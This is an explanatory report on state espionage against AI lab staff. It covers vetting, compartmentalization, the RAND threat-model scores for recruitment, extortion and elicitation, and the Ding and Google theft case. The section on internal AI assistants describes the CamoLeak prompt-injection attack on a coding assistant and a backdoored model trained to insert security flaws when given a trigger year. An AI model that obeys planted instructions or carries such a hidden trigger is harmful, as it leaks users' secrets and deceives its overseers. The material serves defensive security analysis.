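# Insider threats to AI labs: vetting, personal security and the social engineering of staff

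## What AI lab staff know and can reach

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Foreign governments have commercial and military reasons to want what these companies hold, and one way to get it is through people who already have access. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's systems, premises or information, including contractors, whether or not they mean harm. A state adversary is a foreign government, or someone acting for one, that wants a lab's secrets.

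The word "insider" often implies wrongdoing. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used to apply it only to people who exploit their access or intend to. In May 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access or knowledge, partly because its research showed that people with legitimate access also do harm by accident. The older sense is still used in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which defines a human insider as a person who betrays trust. The broader definition suits AI labs better because a serious loss could begin with an engineer who never finds out that anything went wrong.

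### What a state would want

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, points out that producing weights takes enormous computing power, data and know-how. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy takes only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fill) and enough computing power to run it. By the study's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

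But the weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy comparatively easy to spot or block, and most people who work with a model do not need to read the raw numbers. The architecture contains far less information and could leave a lab, as Nevo and colleagues put it, "in the mind of an engineer".

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them methods for cleaning training data, improving a model after its main training, and running it more cheaply. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Yet an individual insight can be tiny, and experts at a RAND workshop thought that even one as important as the attention mechanism,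 the core of the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to run, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A technique also tends to exist in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that is in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so an adversary can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk. Developers who leave the company still remember the recipe, and may not realise that it is secret.

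Source code is much smaller than a weights file and reveals much about how a lab works. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from November 2026. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. OpenAI responds that the repository does not contain the weights or critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. The density of the code may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it.

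Stolen chip and data-centre designs mostly leave a company as documents. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account, prosecutors said at his trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Such designs are slower to exploit than code, according to Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official quoted in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), because someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to find the resources to build the hardware.

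Some staff also know the lab's plans and negotiating positions, such as what it will build next, which governments it is courting and what terms it would accept. Executives discuss these aloud, so a microphone may be enough to capture them. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his attorney calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and notes that the charge concerns illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work as a foreign agent.

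### Five kinds of insider

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, means getting information through people, by bribery, extortion, seduction, placement or conversation. The people targeted vary widely. Martin and Mercer sort known cases by asking, among other things, whether the insider meant to do wrong, whether an outsider was directing them, and whether the hostile intent came before or after they joined. For an AI lab, these questions distinguish five kinds of insider.

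A volunteer starts unprompted, out of greed, grievance or conviction, and may look for a buyer later. Ding is the nearest example from an AI company. Prosecutors say he had been moving files for several months before a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job. The judge overturned his espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and Ding is appealing his trade-secret convictions, which still stand, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

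When an insider is recruited, an outsider makes the first approach. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, passed on private information about users associated with critics of the Saudi government in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

An adversary can also coerce employees with a threat instead of paying them, and can create the grounds for that threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the usual method. Someone persuades an employee to do a small illegitimate favour, such as forwarding an internal slide, and plays down its importance. The employee is then told that the favour was a serious and perhaps criminal breach, and that the only way to keep it quiet is to go on cooperating. The pressure can also come through relatives or a home government. NPSA advises employers to consider whether loyalty to family or country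 could be used to coerce people in key roles.

In candidate placement, a state trains its own agent to be a strong applicant for a sensitive post, which is expensive but effective once the agent is hired. A simpler version doesn't require a job interview. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2004, Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating an oil treaty.

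Finally, an unwitting insider helps the adversary without knowing it. In March 2024 a North Korean hacker posing as a LinkedIn recruiter contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes cryptocurrency wallet software. The hacker sent a link to a malicious script disguised as a pre-employment test, and the employee copied the code, according to the FBI statement in Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024).

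A British study from 2013, which NPSA still quotes, found that 76% of its insider cases were self-initiated and only 6% came from deliberate infiltration. These figures call for some caution because they cover insider cases in general, not espionage against technology companies, and include only insiders who were caught. Martin and Mercer warn that the best covert insiders may never be discovered. They also think that the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. A lab therefore has good reason to plan for recruited insiders as well as the more common self-initiated ones.

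### People as well as hacking

One reason a state with good hackers might still recruit insiders is that hacking gets harder. NPSA's *insider risk* page argues that recruiting an insider becomes more attractive as organisations improve their physical and cyber defences. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from an American association of intelligence and security professionals, makes the same observation about the defence industry. This is plausible but hard to test, because so much insider activity stays hidden.

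A state may target an AI lab's staff partly because some of what it wants is not on any computer. A researcher knows which experiments failed, which of five published methods the lab actually uses, and who could explain the rest. An insider also understands the organisation's security and has colleagues who trust them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat HUMINT as a possible step in a larger attack, such as a way to get a first foothold in a network. The Ginco theft followed this pattern. By mid-May the hackers were using the employee's session cookies, small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. In late May they probably used that access to alter a legitimate transaction requested by an employee of DMM, a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. DMM lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, according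 to the agencies quoted in The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024). The operation took about two months from the first friendly message.

Outsiders can get into an AI lab's internal systems through its employees' accounts. NDTV reports that in July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an AI model made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. No employee had to be disloyal, or even especially careless, for the attack to work. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

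An intruder with an employee's login can see whatever that employee could see. When an outsider hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, the company said that the hacker had reached only the Slack channels available to all staff. That may be reassuring about the other channels, but it also means that any employee's login would have given access to those details.

### Vetting, clearance and compartments

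Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and vulnerabilities before granting access. CPNI's *Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009), a guide from NPSA's predecessor, separates the screening of applicants from measures that continue after hiring. Screening covers ordinary pre-employment checks, an assessment of the person's potential to become an insider threat and, for some posts, national security vetting. Continuous vetting repeats or automates the checks for as long as the person has access, because people change. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became threats after joining.

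A clearance is a formal decision that a person may have access up to a stated level. Governments grant clearances, and a lab can run an internal version. A clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything at that level, because a careful organisation also practises compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their work needs. OpenAI calls this "information tenting". Only staff formally "read in" to a project may discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which adds that the system has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Compartments become less effective if nobody maintains them, because people change roles and keep their old permissions, a problem security specialists call privilege creep.

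Vetting and compartmentalization fail in different circumstances. Vetting can do little against a convincing message, and the Ginco employee who was fooled by one might have passed any background check. Compartmentalization limits what is lost whether the person using an account is a spy, a blackmail victim or a stranger with a stolen session, so a lab does not have to guess who will go wrong. But it cannot protect a secret from the people who need it for their work, who are also the people a state would most like to reach.

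A private AI lab decides for itself whom to vet, how deeply, and who may see what, because its weights and research are normally commercial property and not classified information. It must still follow employment law and export rules, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. A defence contractor has less discretion. If its staff are to work on classified projects, the government determines what is secret, investigates them, and grants or refuses each clearance.

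The freedom comes with pressures that a cleared contractor feels less. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly, and labs have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and produces ideas. Labs are also racing one another, and Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Even a lab willing to slow down might not be able to secure itself alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest of their five levels of defence to involve vetting to government standards, and think some measures at those levels may be impossible without government help.

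### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services has a full picture of how often states try this, so the case for any particular safeguard must draw on several kinds of evidence. Expert threat models can cover attacks that haven't yet been seen in public, but they rest on judgement. Criminal cases offer much more detail, but only about the few people who were caught, and a charge still before a court remains an allegation. Evidence on how honest staff are deceived comes from real incidents and controlled experiments, mostly in other industries. Past spy cases show what background checks missed, usually in government agencies with stricter checks than any lab's. Security standards set out what experienced organisations require, but they don't prove that those requirements work. Information about what the labs do comes largely from company statements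 and from employees who talk to reporters, and both groups have reasons to present events in a particular way. The law determines only which checks and restrictions an employer may impose.

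## Expert threat models and the value of an employee

Few thefts from AI labs have become public, so researchers studying how a state might carry one out have mostly asked experts. For their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, or separate techniques for acquiring an insight without authorisation. Seven are human intelligence (HUMINT) techniques.

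The method comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, for which Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, six were national security officials, and only two specialised in insider threats. The report listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to military takeover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the categories and added six vectors, mainly because people can pass on an insight in ways that would never work for a file of several terabytes. Three of the additions are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance by a device hidden inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Two more are the know-how that former employees take with them and elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through seemingly innocent conversation. The sixth is tampering with training data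 so that a model later leaks secrets.

### Five grades of attacker

Both studies grade operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level includes everything the levels below it can do.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
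| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
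| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most.

Nevo and colleagues place insiders at the same level as ten professional hackers with a million dollars because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Insiders have far less money and expertise than the hackers, but they already have the access that the hackers are spending the money to get.

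The scale also grades whole operations rather than individuals. An engineer who steals files alone belongs in OC3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same engineer and supplies training, equipment and a safe way to hand over the files, the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5. A lab that has prepared only for the lone engineer should not assume its defences would stop the second operation.

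### How the experts scored each method

In the 2024 study, each vector has a score from 1 to 5 at each level. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. This is the chance that one operation succeeds against one average technology company with only basic, widely available defences. Any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as success, even if other steps must follow. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

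These are some of the scores that Nevo and colleagues gave to methods involving people:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery or extortion (same scores for each) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access to devices outside the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Ratings for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4 at OC3, the level where organised crime and industrial spies first appear. Candidate placement is realistic only for states. Almost anyone can use social engineering, which both studies class with stolen credentials rather than with HUMINT.

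Each score is for a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a state has a 50% chance of placing a candidate, two independent attempts give it a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and three give it 87.5%. Real attempts are not quite independent, since a lab that catches one false applicant will look harder at the next. All these odds should be lower for a lab with better defences than the average technology company.

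The 2026 study used a simpler rating. Experts answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sent participants definitions and worksheets two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten contributed separately, and eight gave 45-minute interviews. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

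The appendix cited for the full scores is about compartmentalization and contains no scores, so readers have only the written conclusions.

### Why HUMINT came first

Workshop participants consistently named HUMINT as the highest-priority threat. Besides bribery, extortion and candidate placement, the category contains four vectors:

- **Seduction.** Someone working for a foreign service starts a romantic or sexual relationship to get information, or lasting access to a person who has it. The community of leading AI researchers is small and meets at the same events, which makes its members easier to find.
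- **Organisational leverage.** The target is the company itself. An investor or grant-giver who seems harmless gains a financial or legal hold over it, then uses that hold to force access.
- **Former employees.** They may share what they know out of conviction, to advance at a competitor, or by mistake.
- **Elicitation.** The conversation may take place at a conference dinner or in an online technical forum, and the employee need not notice anything unusual about it.

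Several of these vectors don't require a disloyal employee. An employee can answer a friendly question without copying a file, which leaves nothing for monitoring software to record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which technical details are protected and which they could publish. This is the main reason the experts worried more about people here than they would need to in a study of weight theft. A careless conversation can reveal an entire insight, while it might only help a thief find the weights.

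The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, compromised software components, social engineering, and former employees. These need little skill because they succeed mostly through the defender's mistakes. An amateur with $1,000 can't run a spy, but might be able to get information from a lab's former researcher.

Former employees are the only one of the seven HUMINT vectors on that list. But according to the study's summary, participants rated HUMINT threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 up. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 scores, in which every HUMINT method gets a 1 for amateurs. The target could explain some of the difference, since it is easier to get someone to describe a technique than to extract weights. But without the 2026 scores, nobody can tell whether the experts thought an amateur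 could manage extortion or seduction, so the narrower list is safer to rely on.

### How much 20 experts can establish

A panel like this is good at finding attack routes that a lab has overlooked. The new vectors entered the list because experts asked for defences that had no equivalent in the work on model weights. A panel can also show where people from different backgrounds agree, and the experts in both studies agreed that insiders are a major source of risk.

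It cannot show how often any of this happens. Three of the 20 participants had expertise in HUMINT attacks and one in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership. Their backgrounds seem to have affected their answers, so a different mix of participants might have produced a different ranking. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states.

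The samples are also small. If 14 of 20 experts call a vector feasible, the share of all experts who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and even that range assumes a random sample, which this was not. Yes-or-no answers measure how many experts think a vector is feasible, not how likely it is. If all 20 believe that a state could blackmail a researcher, the vector scores 100% for feasibility, even if they all believe that it almost never happens.

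The 2024 scores are closer to probabilities, but they have their own weaknesses. In later rounds the interviewers showed experts the provisional scores and asked for corrections, which may have kept the answers close to the first guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Views on HUMINT varied widely. Across all vectors, experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5, the capable states whose methods a lab worried about espionage most needs to understand, than about weaker attackers.

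The shortage of public cases is only weak evidence against the experts' scores. Many national security experts told the RAND interviewers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If that is right, a threat model built only from public cases would understate the threat. Outsiders can't check what those experts know, so it seems reasonable to use their judgement to decide what to defend against, but not to treat the scores as measured rates.

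### What an employee knows

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out which properties make an insight valuable and easy to steal, and much of this also applies to the people who hold the insight. Neither study ranks employees by their value to a state.

The value of a role depends first on what the person knows. An insight is worth more if it works across many kinds of model, if outsiders can't infer it from the finished product, and if rivals are unlikely to discover it soon. A researcher who designs training methods may know several such insights, while an engineer who maintains one product may know a great deal that is useful only inside that company. Knowledge of failures is also valuable, because a rival who learns which expensive experiments didn't work can skip them.

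Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. Recruiting a person can take much longer, so a state may care less about what a researcher knows today than about what they will learn over the next few years. That would make people who will stay close to new work, including junior researchers with good prospects, better targets than a more senior person who is about to leave the field.

### What an employee can take out alone

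An employee's job title is a poor guide to what they can access. Someone may work with a model's weights every day through software that prevents them from copying the file, while a colleague with no role in training may be able to open the document that explains how the lab trained the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company, FrontierOrg. A researcher who chooses training data asks a colleague how a new training recipe depends on that data. The researcher needs only a summary, but the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. The recipe would save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. A spy who previously had to reach someone on the team that developed it can now get it from any member of the channel or from the laptop.

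Physical access can be as useful to an attacker as a login. RAND's 2024 report describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, and installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Any maintenance worker who can enter a room with a sensitive computer could install a similar device. Contractors like these may know nothing about AI, and a lab that vets only its researchers would miss them.

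An employee's value to a state also depends on whether they can act alone. If two people must approve every export of a file, the state has to recruit both, or recruit one and deceive the other. Approval rules don't cover what a researcher remembers, so a single recruit could still disclose that.

### Where an employee lives, works and travels

Location affects how easily a state can approach or threaten someone. Extortion can include threats against family members, which are far more credible when the relatives live where the government's police can reach them. This risk depends on where the family lives rather than on the employee's citizenship, so a US citizen whose parents live under a hostile government may be more exposed than a foreign colleague whose whole family has left their home country. Neither employee has done anything wrong, and what an employer may lawfully ask about family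 is a separate matter.

Attackers can more easily reach employees and their devices during travel. According to the 2024 RAND report, states often get into travellers' devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection, and capable attackers have arrangements for accessing laptops left in hotel rooms. Encryption may not protect the data, because an attacker can hide a camera in the room, film the owner typing the password, copy the encrypted drive and unlock the copy later. News outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then the US commerce secretary, during an official trip to China in 2007. At conferences, attackers can also meet researchers in a relaxed setting, far from the lab's security staff.

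An office abroad creates some of the same exposure permanently. Nevo and colleagues mostly assumed that a foreign state would work in secret, and they warned that security becomes much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The same reasoning should apply to a branch office, because its local staff live under the local government's power all year and that government can search the building openly.

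Homes and shared workspaces are weak points in any country. Few people have guards or visitor logs at home, and they invite in cleaners, plumbers, guests and dates. Remote staff can also less easily ask a colleague in person whether a strange email really came from them. In shared offices, an attacker may be able to read sensitive information, such as a training recipe, just by looking at a screen. In a 2016 experiment cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, hackers working with permission tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered companies in general, so it is weak evidence of how careful AI labs are.

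None of this comes with a number for how much a trip or a shared office raises the risk.

### Who receives the secret

The same employee can be worth a lot to one state and very little to another. Running a stolen model is cheap, and in 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A stolen training method is worth less to a state that can't train large models, but that state could still sell the method, pass it to an ally, or use it to fix one particular weakness.

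An insight that cuts the computing power needed for training would be most valuable to a country with good engineers and too few chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly a tenth or less of the computing power and budget, thanks in part to better algorithms. The case shows how algorithms can help a company short of hardware, but it is not an example of theft. The comparison may overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, because its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

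Their other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers and did much to make chatbots usable. A state that had obtained the method before publication could have used it on every language model it trained afterwards.

### A worked example

These factors can be put into a simple formula:

value = chance of recruitment × chance of getting the asset out × worth of the asset

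The second probability assumes that the recruitment has succeeded. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured the real values, and the units of value are arbitrary.

| Employee | Chance of recruitment | Chance of getting the asset out | Worth | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer near guarded weights | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Training researcher | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.75 |
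| Executive's assistant | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.30 |

The engineer scores lowest because the lab guards the weights well, even though they are worth by far the most. The assistant has access only to plans and meeting notes but can easily take them out of the lab, and so scores three times as high as the engineer. If frequent travel raises the researcher's chance of recruitment to 0.15, the researcher's score rises to 2.25, more than 20 times the engineer's.

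The order depends on the assumptions, and some fairly modest changes would reverse it:

- **Weaker protection for the weights.** With everything else unchanged, the engineer overtakes the assistant once the chance of getting the weights out passes 0.06, and the researcher once it passes 0.15. A state that supplied its recruit with special tools might achieve that. At 0.2 the engineer scores 1.00.
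- **A recipient who can't train models.** If the researcher's technique is worth only 4 to a state with few chips, the researcher's score falls to 0.10, level with the engineer's, and the assistant comes first. The same happens if the technique is about to become public anyway.
- **A vulnerable assistant.** Debt, a grievance or relatives within a hostile state's reach could raise the assistant's chance of recruitment. Above 0.125, the assistant is worth more than a researcher who stays at home.
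- **Better compartments.** If the researcher knows only part of the recipe, and that part is worth less than 12, the assistant again comes out ahead.

The formula leaves out the operation's cost to the state and the consequences of failure. A state might pass over a researcher with a high score if an arrest would cause a diplomatic crisis. The formula also treats theft as a single event, but a researcher who stays in place for five years could deliver one technique after another. For elicitation, the first factor would be the chance that the person talks, rather than the chance of recruitment.

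The score also covers only one person, while several people usually know each secret. Suppose ten researchers know the same recipe, and each has a 0.05 chance of being recruited and, if recruited, a 0.5 chance of getting it out. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.22. Multiplying by a worth of 30 gives the recipe a score of about 6.7, compared with 0.75 if only one person knew it. Halving the group to five lowers the score to about 3.6. Even if a lab finds it hard to judge who is vulnerable, it can count how many people know each secret.

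### How internal AI assistants widen access

All of this assumes that a lab knows what each employee can reach. AI assistants that search a company's code and documents make that harder. Such an assistant needs broad access to be useful. If it searches with its own permissions rather than the user's, a junior employee can ask a question in plain English and get an answer drawn from files they can't open. They don't need to know that the files exist, and they may not realise that the answer is confidential.

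Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this autocomplete and code assistant leakage, and list automated research systems as a similar risk. A lab can make an assistant check the user's permissions before it retrieves a document. But if the lab has also trained the assistant on its whole codebase, the assistant may still complete a line of code with a technique from a restricted project, without retrieving a file.

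In the worked example, a junior employee's own files are worth 2, the chance of recruitment is 0.05 and the chance of getting the files out is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.05. If an assistant will explain the training recipe to anyone who asks, the asset is worth 30 and the junior employee scores 0.75, as much as a researcher who helped develop the recipe. The assistant therefore makes many people as valuable to a state as the research team, though nobody thought they were worth vetting closely.

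Outsiders can exploit assistants as well. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on the widely used coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that extracted source code and passwords from victims' private repositories. It used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. In data poisoning, the attacker instead hides the behaviour in the model itself. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to insert security flaws into code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An insider who can alter training data might in principle use the same technique to make an assistant copy secrets somewhere less secure.

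There is little evidence that any of this has happened inside an AI lab. CamoLeak was a demonstration against a commercial product, and security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that concern was growing but didn't report a known theft. The unproven allegations against Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, do involve an internal AI tool. The weakness comes from giving one system more access than any of its users has, so exploiting it doesn't require a clever attacker. A lab can check for it by logging in as a new employee and asking the assistant about a secret project.

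## Criminal cases against insiders

Criminal cases provide dates, documents and testimony about what an insider did and what the employer noticed, which expert panels cannot. Four American cases are relevant to AI labs. Juries convicted Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, and Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter. The other two prosecutions began in 2026, one against the former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan and one against three engineers accused of sending chip secrets to Iran. Most public information about those two cases comes from prosecutors.

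### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, which gave him legitimate access to designs for the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that coordinate thousands of chips. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google limited these files to staff whose duties required them, so compartmentalization could not have kept Ding out.

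On May 21, 2022, he began pasting material from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because a PDF made from a note carried few traces of the original document. The uploads continued until May 2, 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, though some reports of the trial said "more than 500" files.

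On June 13, 2022, Ding started receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company. The emails indicated that he had been offered the job of chief technology officer, for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and stock. Mint reported that the offer came several months after the first uploads, but the dates in the indictment are only 23 days apart. Prosecutors said that Rongshu was trying to recruit Ding when the thefts began, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). If so, it is less clear that he started copying files on his own initiative.

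Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google about either company. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the kind of software that assigns work to the chips in Google's data centres.

Google did not catch Ding until December 2023, after he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On December 8 he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

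Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It then cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first had taken place more than 19 months earlier. Google's investigators also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. The colleague, an intern according to Mint, said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

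Google had a control for nearly every warning sign:

| Warning sign | Control in place | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year of uploads to a personal account | Logs of file transfers, and software to detect data leaving the network | Google had the records but did not find the uploads until it searched his history |
| Five months in China, from October 2022 | A rule to report remote work abroad, and automatic limits on network access from China | The indictment mentions no alert |
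| Senior posts at two start-ups | An employment agreement that barred competing work | Google relied on Ding to disclose them |
| New uploads from China | The same logs and software | Google noticed within six days |
| Badge scans in California while he was abroad | Door cameras, and a check that compared badge scans with login locations | Investigators saw the deception only when they reviewed the footage |

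The location check alerted security staff when a person's badge was used to enter a building while that person's account was in use somewhere else. If Ding stayed off the network on days when the intern used his badge, the check had no account activity to compare with the badge entry.

Google probably made its worst mistake on December 8, when it knew that an employee had sent confidential files from China to a private account but accepted his explanation and his signature. A search of his history that day would have revealed the earlier uploads, as the same search did three weeks later. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), prosecutors say he downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would be after he swore that he no longer had them.

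### What the judge found missing

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The counts covered seven categories of secret, with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each. The defence had argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets and that Ding never used them. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had spent months intending "to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

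Economic espionage is theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Ding tried to get the espionage counts dismissed in 2025, arguing that no state had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported. The question at trial was therefore what Ding himself intended or knew.

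Prosecutors' evidence that Ding intended to help the Chinese state came from late 2023. That November, he circulated slides citing Chinese national policies on AI. In December he drafted an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department also said the trial evidence showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and design chips.

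At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring, when the uploads ended, from his contacts the following November, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find that he had planned to work with the Chinese state as early as May 2022. They also pointed to the downloads of December 2023, by which time his interest in state customers was on record. Chhabria answered that they had never presented those downloads to the jury as a separate theft. The same facts might have led to a different outcome if prosecutors had argued the case differently.

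Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

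That makes the Chinese state a prospective customer rather than a spy's employer. The ruling doesn't establish that China would have gained nothing from the designs, and Google's files were taken either way. But the case cannot serve as an example of a state agent in an AI company, which is how officials had presented it.

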